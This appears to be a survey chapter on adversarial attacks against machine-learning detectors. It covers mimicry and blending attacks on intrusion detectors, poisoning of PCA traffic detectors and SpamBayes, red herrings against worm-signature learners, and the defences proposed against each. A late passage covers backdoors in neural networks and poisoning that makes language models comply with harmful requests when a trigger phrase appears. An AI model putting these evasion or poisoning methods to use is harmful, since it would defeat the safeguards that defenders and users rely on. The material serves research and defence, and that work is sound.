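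Other researchers worked on recognising disguised bad words. In *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space*, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley borrowed a technique that biologists use to compare mutating genes, so that a filter would recognise a misspelled word as similar to the original. A simple form of the idea uses every run of four characters as a feature. "Mortgage" contains five such runs, and "mortgaqe" keeps three of them ("mort", "ortg" and "rtga"). A follow-up paper, *Relaxed Online SVMs*, reports that four-character features consistently gave the best results on spam. These features make it harder to disguise a sales pitch, but a linear filter adds up the scores of the character strings, so good strings can still offset bad ones.

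### Why it made sense to count words

Most of these experiments measured an attack by the number of words the spammer changed. Lowd and Meek described this measure as representing a spammer who wants to add or disguise as few words as possible. Spammers had reasons to limit their changes, since each disguised word makes the pitch harder to read and each added word gives the recipient more irrelevant text to get through. Added words also later become training data for the filter. Lowd and Meek stopped adding words once a message passed, partly because extra words would have given the filter more useful information.

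Lowd and Meek gave every change the same cost partly for convenience, because their guarantee of at most twice the minimum number of changes depends on it. They acknowledged that this was less expressive than giving each word its own cost. Nelson and colleagues allowed higher costs for features like the web address where the customer is supposed to buy, and an attacker could set an infinite cost for any feature he must not change.

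Counting added words also overstates the damage to a message when the reader never sees them. The hidden-text tricks in Graham-Cumming's catalogue let a spammer add 100 words with almost no damage to the pitch. The count works best for visible changes. In the retraining experiment, Lowd and Meek also used it as a fixed limit. If the filter still blocked a message after 100 added words, they sent the original instead.

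## Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors

A spammer can pad a message with innocent words because readers ignore them. An intruder can similarly pad an attack to hide it, if he can find actions that look normal to the detector and have no effect. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto worked out when this is possible and tried it on an existing detector. In the Berkeley taxonomy, a mimicry attack is an exploratory integrity attack.

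### Harmless calls as filler

The detector in their study watches a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, send data and so on. Forrest and her colleagues designed this kind of detector in the 1990s, by analogy with an immune system that recognises the body's own cells. During training, the detector stores every sequence of six consecutive calls that the program makes. Later, it counts the sequences it hasn't stored and treats a large number of them as a sign that an intruder has taken over the program.

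A simplified detector that stores pairs of calls has the same weakness. Suppose a program's normal behaviour includes "open, read, close" and "read, write, close". An intruder who runs "open, write, close" produces the unfamiliar pair "open, write". Adding a read after the open gives "open, read, write, close". Every pair in this sequence is familiar, although the program has never made these four calls in this order.

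The extra read must not interfere with the attack. Wagner and Soto pointed out that a system call with an invalid argument fails and does nothing. The detectors they knew of ignored whether a call succeeded, so nearly every system call could serve as filler. Almost all of these detectors also ignored what a call acted on, so they couldn't distinguish opening a harmless file from opening the password file.

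Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder knows how the detector works and can guess most of its database, because the same software behaves similarly on different machines. They also assumed that the intruder can take control of the program unnoticed. Many break-ins make no system calls, so the detector can record only the calls the intruder makes afterwards.

They then turned the intruder's problem into a formal test. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of sequences that do what the intruder wants. He can evade the detector exactly when some sequence belongs to both sets:

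A ∩ M ≠ ∅

If the attack needs the calls M₁ to Mₙ in that order, and N is the set of harmless fillers, then M contains every sequence of the form

N\* M₁ N\* M₂ N\* … N\* Mₙ N\*

where N\* stands for any number of fillers. To check runs of six calls, the detector only needs to remember the last five. A program can therefore represent the detector as a network of states and search it for a path that includes the attack's calls in the right order. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the search took less than a second.

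Wagner and Soto tested pH, the only detector of this type whose full source code they could get. They trained it for two days on a file-transfer server handling hundreds of large downloads, then picked a published exploit more or less at random. pH detected the original exploit. Their first search for a disguised version found nothing, because three of the exploit's system calls were unreachable through the server's normal behaviour. Two of the three were needed only to give the intruder an interactive command line. Wagner and Soto reasoned that an intruder might be equally satisfied with adding a secret administrator account, which takes different calls. A few hours later, they had a sequence of about 135 calls, of which 8 carried out the attack and the rest were filler. Every run of calls in it was one pH had seen in training, so no alarm threshold would have caught it.

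This success comes from a single trial with one exploit, one server and one detector. Wagner and Soto did not build a working exploit from the sequence. They checked the sequence against stide, a stricter detector of the same family, which accepted it.

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion independently reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They modified common exploits to evade the detector, and Wagner and Soto described Tan and colleagues' treatment as much more thorough and the experimental results as compelling. Such evasion is possible because the detector checks a fixed number of calls at a time. A detector that checks six calls at a time cannot detect an unfamiliar sequence of seven if both six-call runs inside it are familiar.

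### Matching the bytes of normal traffic

Network detectors examine packets instead of system calls. PAYL, which Wang and Stolfo of Columbia University published in 2004, learns how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in normal packets of a given length. To score a new packet, it measures how far each byte value's frequency is from the average, divides that difference by the standard deviation, and adds up the results. A second version does the same for pairs of adjacent bytes.

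The intrusion detector PAYL was good at catching polymorphic attacks, which change their appearance every time to avoid matching a known signature. These attacks still don't look like normal web traffic, which is mostly printable text. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues also made each version resemble the traffic that the detector had learned from.

Their attacker already controls a machine that communicates with the target, so he can watch normal traffic and build his own copy of the detector's profile. He knows how the detector works but not its exact alarm threshold. He replaces each byte value in the body of the attack with one that is common in normal traffic, then adds padding to correct the remaining differences in frequency. For a perfect match, the shortest possible padded length is

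padded length = δ × original length

where δ is the overuse of the most overused byte value, meaning its frequency in the substituted attack divided by its frequency in normal traffic. If the letter "e" makes up 10% of a 200-byte attack but only 4% of normal traffic, and no other value is more overused, δ is 2.5 and the attack grows to 500 bytes. The 20 occurrences of "e" are then 4% of the total. A substitution that pairs the commonest attack bytes with the commonest normal bytes keeps δ low.

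The attacker cannot disguise everything this way. The target has to reverse the substitution before it can run the attack, so the packets must also carry a decoder and a substitution table. The packets also need the bytes that exploit the flaw. All of these count towards a packet's score, and the attacker has to choose the rest of the packet to compensate.

Fogla and colleagues collected about 15 days of web traffic to their department at Georgia Tech in November 2004. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days (4.4 million packets) and gave the attacker access to the last day's traffic. Depending on packet length, the attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets to learn a usable profile for single bytes and 18 to 40 for byte pairs. The attack exploited a known flaw in Windows Media Services.

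For comparison, they first tried CLET, an existing tool that pads attacks but doesn't substitute bytes. PAYL could catch every CLET attack while flagging no more than 1 normal packet in 10,000. The blended attacks scored much lower. Fogla and colleagues did not report a success percentage, but they did report how many packets the attacker had to spread the attack over to stay below the alarm threshold. The table shows the better of their two substitution methods in each case:

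| Normal packets flagged | 418-byte packets: single bytes / pairs | 730-byte packets: single bytes / pairs | 1,460-byte packets: single bytes / pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Spreading the attack over more packets leaves more room for padding in each one. Even a detector that flagged a tenth of all normal packets, which few network operators would tolerate, could not stop the attack. Modelling pairs of bytes helped only slightly. The attacks scored higher on this model, but normal packets did too, so the detector's owner had to raise the threshold.

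### A hard problem with good approximate solutions

Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, asked whether a program could produce blended attacks for any detector of this general kind. They represented detectors as networks of states, much as Wagner and Soto had done, but their problem was much harder than Wagner and Soto's. They proved that finding an encoding the detector accepts is NP-complete.

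The difficulty comes from using one substitution table for the whole attack. An attacker who encodes a certain byte value as "e" has to do so everywhere that value occurs, whereas an intruder who adds a filler call at one point can still choose any filler later. The packet also contains the table, which has to look normal too.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₈ is true", the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy all of them. Fogla and Lee turned each variable into an attack byte with two possible substitutes, one meaning true and the other false. They turned each condition into a string of three attack bytes and a section of the detector that accepts the seven combinations satisfying the condition and rejects the eighth. Any encoding that gets through the whole detector solves the original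 problem. A program that could find such encodings efficiently in every case could therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

Approximate solutions were good enough in practice. For single bytes, Fogla and Lee wrote the problem as an integer program, as Dalvi and colleagues had done for spam, and solved it with CPLEX, a commercial solver. On the same data as before, CPLEX took an average of 6.5 seconds to find a solution within 0.2% of the best possible one. The scores were almost identical to those from the earlier method of matching common bytes to common bytes, so that method had already been close to optimal.

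The attack on the pair model used hill climbing, which starts with a random encoding, then repeatedly picks an entry at random and makes the change to it that most improves the score. When it gets stuck, it randomises a few entries and continues. A run of 25,000 steps took about ten minutes and gave better results than the earlier method in most cases. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal packets, the smallest attack that got past the pair model took three packets of 730 bytes.

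The hardness result therefore gives the owner of a detector like PAYL little assurance, since it concerns the worst case and an attacker only needs a score below the threshold. It may hinder defenders more than attackers. Fogla and Lee point out that even deciding whether any blended attack exists is hard in general, so an owner may be unable to prove that a detector is safe from such attacks.

### The disguised attack must still run

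In the 2004 spam model, every word the spammer changes adds to his cost. The intruders in these studies can make very large changes to what the detector measures. Wagner and Soto's disguised sequence has about 17 times as many calls as the attack inside it, and a blended attack may replace every byte of its original body. In terms of Lowd and Meek's adversarial cost function, any version of the attack that still works has a cost near zero, however different it looks, while the cost of any other version is infinite.

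Fogla and colleagues had two secondary requirements for blended attacks. The attacks should be small, because an owner could otherwise detect them by their size, and the blending should be quick. Neither requirement limits how far an attack can move from its original position in the detector's features.

Whether an attack counts as working also depends on which outcomes the intruder would accept. Wagner and Soto's first search found no way past the detector, and a tester who stopped there would have declared the server safe from this exploit. They succeeded only after changing the intruder's goal, which meant using a different set M.

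Choosing normal-looking feature values is much easier than producing an attack that has them. An attacker can copy normal byte frequencies from the profile, but he then needs a packet that has these frequencies and still takes over the server. How close he can get depends on which transformations he can use. Fogla and Lee also tried encoding the attack with XOR, which combines each byte with a byte of a key. Both the key and the result have to look normal, which is harder to arrange than a substitution. With the two shorter packet lengths, the XOR attacks had anomaly scores on the single-byte model at least twice as high as those of the substitution attacks.

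A test that alters only the feature values may therefore count evasions that no working attack could achieve. If it allows only small changes, it will also miss attacks like the 135-call sequence. Even a test that preserves the attack's logic may be incomplete. Wagner and Soto examined only the calls made after the break-in, but a break-in that requires many unusual calls can set off the alarm before the mimicry begins.

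### How defenders replied

Wagner and Soto recommended that host detectors check the arguments of system calls and whether the calls fail. This would make filler harder for attackers to find. Other researchers had detectors also use information about which of the program's functions had led to each call. Fogla and Lee cite a mimicry attack published in 2005 that can evade even these detectors.

For network traffic, the most detailed reply came from PAYL's own developers. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, presented a detector that stores every distinct sequence of, say, five bytes in its training traffic and ignores how often each one occurs. A packet's score is the share of its sequences that are new:

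score = number of new sequences / total number of sequences

They trained it on 90 hours of traffic to a university web server and tested it on the next 72 hours and on several real worms and other attacks. With five-byte sequences, it detected all the attacks and flagged 0.006% of normal packets. A version that also used sequence frequencies flagged 0.089% of normal packets, because most five-byte sequences are too rare for their frequencies to be reliable.

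To test Anagram against mimicry, Wang and colleagues adapted a worm that Kolesnikov's *Advanced Polymorphic Worms* had described as hiding in normal traffic. They padded its packets with long web addresses from the target site, made up entirely of familiar sequences. Anagram detected every version they tried, because the worm's code still produced enough unfamiliar sequences even in the largest packets, where padding could make up more than 80% of the bytes. In the worst case, detecting every attack meant also flagging about 0.1% of normal packets.

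This attack was fairly weak because the worm hid its code among familiar sequences but did not encode the code itself in them. Fogla and colleagues had described an encoding that uses only familiar pairs of bytes, though it makes the attack very large. None of these papers reports an attempt to do the same with five-byte sequences.

Wang and colleagues expected better attacks, so they made part of Anagram's scoring secret. Each installation randomly divides the positions in a packet between two groups, scores each group separately and uses the higher score. If 60 of a packet's 1,000 sequences are new, the packet as a whole scores 6%, but if 50 of those 60 fall in a group of 400, that group scores 12.5%. An attacker who doesn't know the division can't tell where to put padding. Fogla and colleagues had suggested a similar defense for PAYL, counting pairs of bytes separated by a secret distance.

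In the reported experiments, this randomisation left the false-positive rate at full detection about the same on average, over ten random divisions for each sequence length, though the rate varied more, especially for short sequences. These tests used the ordinary worms, so they don't measure how much the secret hinders an attacker who has planned for it. Wang and colleagues also tried training separate PAYL models on secret parts of each packet. They reported that this stopped the mimicry attack but required substantially more computation, and left the figures for a later paper.

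Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To catch him every time, the owner might have to set the threshold just above zero, and Anagram would then flag between 10% and 25% of all packets. They argued that this could still be useful if the owner sent flagged packets to a shadow server, a slower, closely monitored copy of the real one, instead of blocking them. Harmless requests would then be answered slightly later. They estimated that diverting about 10% of the traffic to a shadow server 20% slower than the real one would add only 1% to the average delay, but their formula gives 2%, and 5% for a quarter of the traffic.

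## Poisoning a detector so that a later attack gets through

A mimicry attack has to fit within what a detector already accepts. If the owner retrains the detector on recent traffic, an intruder can instead first change what the detector accepts and then attack. The Berkeley taxonomy calls this a causative integrity attack. Unlike poisoning meant to make a detector useless, it works best if the owner doesn't notice and keeps trusting the detector.

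### Dragging the mean towards a goal

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues analysed a simple detector that represents each event as a point. It accepts any point within a fixed radius R of the mean of its past data and flags everything else. The owner adds only accepted points when retraining it, so an intruder can't move the mean by repeatedly submitting the forbidden point.

The attacker can, however, submit points that the detector only just accepts. They work best where a straight line from the mean to his goal crosses the boundary. Retraining then moves the mean towards the goal, and the boundary moves with it, so he can place the next points further out. He continues until the goal lies inside the boundary.

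Each point moves the mean less than the one before. If the training set already has n points, a new point at distance R moves the mean by R/(n + 1). Suppose there are N ordinary points to begin with, and the intruder adds M points one at a time, with retraining after each. Measured in radii, the total shift is

D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M)

This sum is never more than ln((N + M)/N). Solving for M gives the minimum effort stated in the paper:

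M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 ordinary points, the intruder needs at least this many:

| Distance of the goal from the original mean | Shift needed (D) | Attack points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 radii | 0.5 | about 650 |
| 2 radii | 1 | about 1,720 |
| 3 radii | 2 | about 6,390 |
| 4 radii | 3 | about 19,090 |

The attacker needs fewer points if he spreads them over more retrainings. With only one retraining, shifting the mean by half a radius takes 1,000 points instead of 650, and no number of points will shift it by a full radius.

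The exponential growth is less reassuring for the owner than it looks. It was derived under the pessimistic assumption that the intruder supplies all the new data, but also for a detector that never discards old data. Huang and colleagues pointed out that such a detector adapts less and less to normal changes. An owner who keeps only the latest 1,000 points avoids this problem, but an intruder who gets 1,000 points accepted has then replaced the whole training set. Kloft and Laskov later extended the analysis to detectors that discard old data.

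### Extra traffic on a backbone network

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tried poisoning a detector designed for real networks. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had published the detector in 2004. It was meant to find unusual surges in traffic, such as those caused by denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with data. A surge between two cities is hard to see on any single link because so much other traffic shares it. But normal traffic volumes tend to rise and fall together across the network, so the detector looks for changes that break this pattern.

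The detector finds the pattern by principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction in which the link volumes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In the network that Rubinstein and colleagues studied, four directions captured most of the variation in 54 link measurements. The detector splits each new measurement into a part along these four directions and a remainder. If the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

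The intruder plans to flood a victim along one network route. In the week before, he sends varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. This increases the variation there, so one of the four directions turns towards the route and the detector treats more of the flood as normal. If a flood is at right angles to all four directions, the remainder is as large as the flood. If one direction has turned to within 30 degrees of the flood, the remainder is at most half as large, and its squared length is at most a quarter of the flood's.

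The study compared three levels of knowledge:

- An uninformed attacker decides at random, at each moment, whether to add a fixed amount of chaff.
- A locally informed attacker can see the current volume on the link where his traffic enters the network. He adds chaff only when the volume is above average, and adds more the further above average it is.
- A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere.

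The locally informed attacker does well because variance depends on squared deviations from the mean. Ignoring the small change in the mean, adding 10 units of chaff when traffic is average raises the squared deviation from 0 to 100, while adding them when traffic is already 20 units above average raises it from 400 to 900. Rubinstein and colleagues solved the globally informed attacker's problem approximately and found that he should add chaff only along the route he plans to attack, even if a busier route shares links with it.

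They used traffic records from Abilene, a research network with 12 sites across the United States. They trained the detector on one week in August 2004. For the following week, they simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in each of the 2,016 five-minute intervals. They chose these two weeks because the detector missed the fewest attacks in them.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of the locally informed attacker's floods and 38% of the globally informed attacker's. With 30% more traffic, the globally informed attacker succeeded about 90% of the time, but an increase that large would probably be noticed.

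An intruder with a 28% chance of success can try again five minutes later, though each failure risks setting off an alarm. Poisoning also gives him more choice of target. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, found that the clean detector was very vulnerable on only two routes, which connected Chicago and Los Angeles. After poisoning, an intruder had a reasonable chance of success on an average route.

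The owner can't solve the problem by adjusting the threshold. With 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector was close to random guessing at any threshold. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that using more than four directions doesn't help either. That earlier abstract gave a slightly lower miss rate for 10% chaff, at 24% of floods.

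### A little more every week

The owner of such a detector typically retrains it every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged, so a large amount of chaff may never reach the training data. The intruder can instead start with a small amount and increase it each week, which Rubinstein and colleagues called the Boiling Frog attack. The detector accepts most of the first week's chaff, and retraining on it makes the detector more tolerant of the larger amount in the second week. The same process repeats in later weeks.

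They tested schedules that raised traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks of 5% increases, the detector missed half of the floods, and with 15% increases it missed more than 70%. On the three slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. It rejected much more on the 15% schedule at first, but after a month enough chaff had got through to lower the rejection rate to a similar level.

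Three increases of 5% compound to about 16%. An attacker who poisons for only one week needs an increase of about 18% to get half of his floods through. The gradual attacker therefore sends almost as much chaff at the peak, and his main advantage is that traffic never rises sharply.

These results come from simulated traffic, because PCA did not work consistently from week to week on the six months of real Abilene data. Rubinstein and colleagues argued that steady simulated traffic is an easy case for the detector, so failing there counts strongly against it. This is a fair argument about PCA, but it does not show how well gradual poisoning would work on a network whose traffic keeps changing for other reasons. Those changes could hide the chaff or undo its effect.

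### ANTIDOTE, a detector based on medians

Variance is easy to manipulate because a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE, the defence Rubinstein and colleagues proposed, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median, multiplied by a constant. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median is 10 and the median distance from it is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, both medians stay the same, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 40.

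ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which this measure, rather than variance, is largest. It also centres the data on a type of median instead of the mean, and it sets the alarm threshold using medians. The old threshold was calculated as if remainders followed a normal distribution, but large remainders were more common in the real data than in a normal distribution.

Nelson reports that, for any given amount of chaff, attackers evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as they evaded the original detector. The two detectors performed similarly on unpoisoned data. Halving the original detector's 28% evasion rate would still let about 14% of attacks through, nearly four times that detector's miss rate on clean data.

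The tests also favour ANTIDOTE because the best-informed attack in them was designed for PCA. This globally informed strategy was the most effective against PCA and the least effective against ANTIDOTE, and Nelson explains that he had not optimised it for ANTIDOTE. Random chaff, which was not tailored to PCA, worked about as well against both detectors. An attacker who knew the owner had switched to medians would presumably do better than these figures suggest, perhaps by making moderate changes to many measurements instead of large changes to a few.

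### Red herrings in worm signatures

The network intruder adds traffic that the detector should reject. Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* that an attacker can mislead a learner even when all the training examples are correctly labeled. By contrast, the spammer who sent the decoy about the watch needed the recipient to mislabel it.

Their target was Polygraph, which learns signatures for worms that change their appearance with each copy. One version of Polygraph collects samples of a worm, finds the byte strings that occur in all of them, and blocks anything that contains every one of those strings. The worm needs some of these strings to break into the vulnerable program, but its author can also add strings that do nothing, called red herrings, and leave them out of later copies.

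In the simplest attack, the first copies of the worm contain all the red herrings, so the signature requires all of them. The worm's author then drops one, and every new copy gets through. When Polygraph captures one of these copies, it removes that string from the signature, and the author drops another. With 400 red herrings, the signature is useless until Polygraph has captured 400 samples. The author has to find out when each new signature appears, but he loses little by acting late.

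A second attack needs no such feedback. Each copy includes each of α red herrings with probability p. After s samples, about α·pˢ of them will have appeared in every sample and become part of the signature. A new copy evades the signature unless it contains all of these, so the share of copies that get through is

F = 1 − p^(α·pˢ)

With 400 red herrings, p = 0.995 and 200 samples, about 147 red herrings remain in the signature and 52% of new copies get through. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula with a real exploit against a web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which they turned into 400 two-byte red herrings, so the attack did not make it longer.

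They then modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. The worm contacts internet addresses at random, the learner watches 1,000 addresses, and every machine receives each new signature instantly. If Polygraph needs only five samples, it stops an ordinary shape-changing worm after about 5,000 infections (0.5% of the machines). A worm that drops its red herrings one at a time infects 330,000 machines (33%) before it is stopped, and the random version infects 305,000.

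The difference comes from the number of samples needed. Between one captured sample and the next, an unblocked worm reaches about one in 1,000 of the remaining machines, so after 400 samples it has reached 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%. This calculation assumes instant updates, so it understates the spread. In practice, the worm would also reach machines while each new signature was being distributed.

Polygraph's naive Bayes version withstood both of these attacks because it sets its threshold from the scores of harmless traffic. Red herrings that never occur in harmless traffic leave this threshold unchanged, so adding them only makes the worm look more suspicious. But Newsome and colleagues found an attack that does work, in which the worm's extra strings also occur together in a small share of harmless traffic. The owner then has to choose between blocking that traffic and missing every copy of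 the worm. They suggested, as one remedy for learners in general, working out what a string does in the attack before relying on it.

### Backdoors in neural networks

Causative integrity attacks returned after 2017 as backdoors in neural networks. The attacker trains a model to make an error of his choice whenever the input contains a trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early example in BadNets, where they trained a classifier to label a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

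A backdoor is harder to notice than the earlier kinds of poisoning. Chaff worsens the PCA detector's results across a whole route, but a model with a backdoor can remain almost as accurate as before on inputs without the trigger, so an owner who tests it on ordinary data may see nothing wrong. The attacker also doesn't need to choose an input during training, because he can add the trigger to any input later.

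Language models are exposed to poisoning because their developers train them on huge amounts of text that other people wrote. In 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested backdoors that made chat models comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data varied widely. In the mean-shifting model, by contrast, the attacker's effort is proportional to the amount of clean data, N. If the 2025 result holds generally, developers can't rely on large training sets to protect language models from poisoning.

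*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack whose success seems to depend on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned samples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples was as effective as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. But 2,000 poisoned samples may already have been more than enough, so this comparison alone doesn't settle the question.

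## Availability attacks that make filters unusable

Some attackers poison a filter so that it blocks legitimate messages, which the Berkeley group called a causative availability attack. A spammer gains if the filter blocks so much real mail that the user switches it off and sees his advertisements, whereas the intruders who poisoned a detector to hide a later attack needed its owner to keep trusting it. A company bidding for a contract gains if the client never receives its competitors' bids. Barreno and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a business owner wants a competitor to lose orders sent by email.

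Virus Bulletin reported in 2006 that Postini, a mail security company, had warned of a similar problem. Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages, and Postini claimed that users who corrected the filter's mistakes would teach it to treat those words as signs of spam. Retraining on padded spam was the only defence that Lowd and Meek had found effective against good-word attacks. If an attacker could exploit that retraining, the filter's owner would have to choose between letting padded spam through and risking the loss of legitimate mail.

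*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested how much damage such an attacker could do to SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Two other popular filters, BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin, used much the same algorithm.

### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes first estimates how strongly each word w indicates spam:

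P(w) = p_S(w) / [ p_S(w) + p_H(w) ]

Here p_S(w) is the share of spam messages in the training mail that contain the word, and p_H(w) is the same share for legitimate messages. A word that is equally common in both gets 0.5. The filter then moves the estimate towards a default value, x, because a word seen only once or twice is weak evidence:

f(w) = [ s · x + N(w) · P(w) ] / [ s + N(w) ]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s determines how much the default counts.

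To score a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines them:

message score = (1 + H − S) / 2

H comes from a statistical test on the word scores and is close to 1 when the words look like spam. S comes from the same test on 1 − f(w) and is close to 1 when the words look legitimate. If a message contains strong evidence for both spam and legitimate mail, H and S are both close to 0 and the score is about 0.5. By default, SpamBayes blocks messages that score above 0.9, passes those that score 0.15 or less, and marks the rest "unsure".

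These formulas make the scores of rare words easy to shift. Suppose the training mail has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, s is 1 and x is 0.5. A colleague's surname that occurs in two legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0.17. If the attacker gets 100 spam messages containing the surname into the training mail, its score rises to 0.98. If those messages also contain a common word that already occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spams, that word's score rises only from 0.20 to 0.23.

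### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can write any message body but can't choose the headers, and that the victim always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. The second assumption is realistic, since the messages are spam. In their main scenario, an organisation filters mail for many users and retrains regularly, perhaps weekly, on everything they receive.

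An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including every possible word in the attack messages, because in this filter adding a word doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. Including every word is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues approximated it with two lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts. The lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also had slang and common misspellings.

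The experiments used mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on the email of the energy company Enron with spam added. The Usenet attack added 101 messages to a training set of 10,000, half of it spam. These attack messages made up 1% of the training data and caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues published a more detailed breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% from the attacker. The row for every possible word is a simulation of the ideal attack:

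| Words in the attack | Legitimate mail passed | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

A user would have to look through the unsure and blocked messages to find the missing mail, which defeats the purpose of the filter.

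As the last column shows, the attack makes the filter catch more spam than before, so the spammer is worse off until the user turns the filter off or starts searching the spam folder. If the user instead deletes the training data and starts again, the spammer gains nothing. The experiments measured only the filter's errors, so they did not test how users would respond.

The 1% figure also understates the attacker's contribution, because each attack message is about as long as a novel. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that 204 messages from the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. At 101 messages, the attacker would therefore have supplied about three quarters of all the words. An owner could easily exclude messages that long. The attacker could respond with shorter word lists, but Nelson and colleagues did not explore this trade-off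 between message size and detection.

### The focused attack

An attacker who knows something about a particular message can block it with much shorter emails. He sends spam containing words he expects the message to include, such as the names of a competing bidder, its products and its employees. If bids follow a common template, he can guess more of the words. Nelson and colleagues called this a focused attack.

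A simulated attack on SpamBayes used a training set of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. The attacker sent 300 messages and guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. When he guessed 30% of the words, SpamBayes classified 60% of the targets differently. The scores of guessed words rose sharply, while those of missed words fell only slightly, so he didn't need to guess most of the message.

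Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attack on 35 targets, with training sets of about 1,000 messages and 1% of the training mail under the attacker's control:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target passed | Target marked unsure | Target blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

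When the attacker guesses half of a target message's words, the filter usually labels the message "unsure", because the remaining words are still strong evidence of legitimate mail. The attack's success therefore depends on how the victim's mail program handles unsure messages. Some programs leave them in the inbox, where the client would still see the competing bid. Others move them to a separate folder that users check only occasionally.

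The focused attack is probably more dangerous. A user soon notices when half of their mail disappears, but may never find out about one missing bid, and has little reason to suspect a problem from the rest of the filter's results.

### Two defences for SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new message before training on it. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains one filter with the message and another without it, then compares their errors on a set of labeled messages. If adding the message causes substantially more errors, the owner leaves it out of the training data.

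In the first test, the results were averages over five trials, each with 20 training messages and 50 test messages. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

The larger test in 2010 used trials with 100 training and 100 test messages. RONI again caught every dictionary attack, but it also rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. A filter trained on the remaining messages passed 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, and blocked 87% of spam, up from 80%. Barreno and colleagues suggested that some ordinary messages happen to confuse the filter as an attack would.

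RONI does much worse against focused attacks because they target a future email that may not resemble anything in the test set. It rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in the target email, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. In the second case, the filter still blocked 66% of the target emails, compared with 86% without RONI.

RONI also increased training time about a hundredfold in these experiments, though the researchers had not tried to make it efficient. It may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam as training data, since these can look more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam. Both are problems for an owner who relies on frequent retraining to keep up with spammers.

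In the SpamBayes mailing list thread *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) pointed other members to the work and suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he was already doing something similar when he trained his filter by hand, "Just intuitively."

The other defence adjusts the thresholds instead of the training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail and spam alike, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even if both are now above the old thresholds. The owner trains a filter on half of the mail, scores the other half, and calculates for each possible threshold t

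g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

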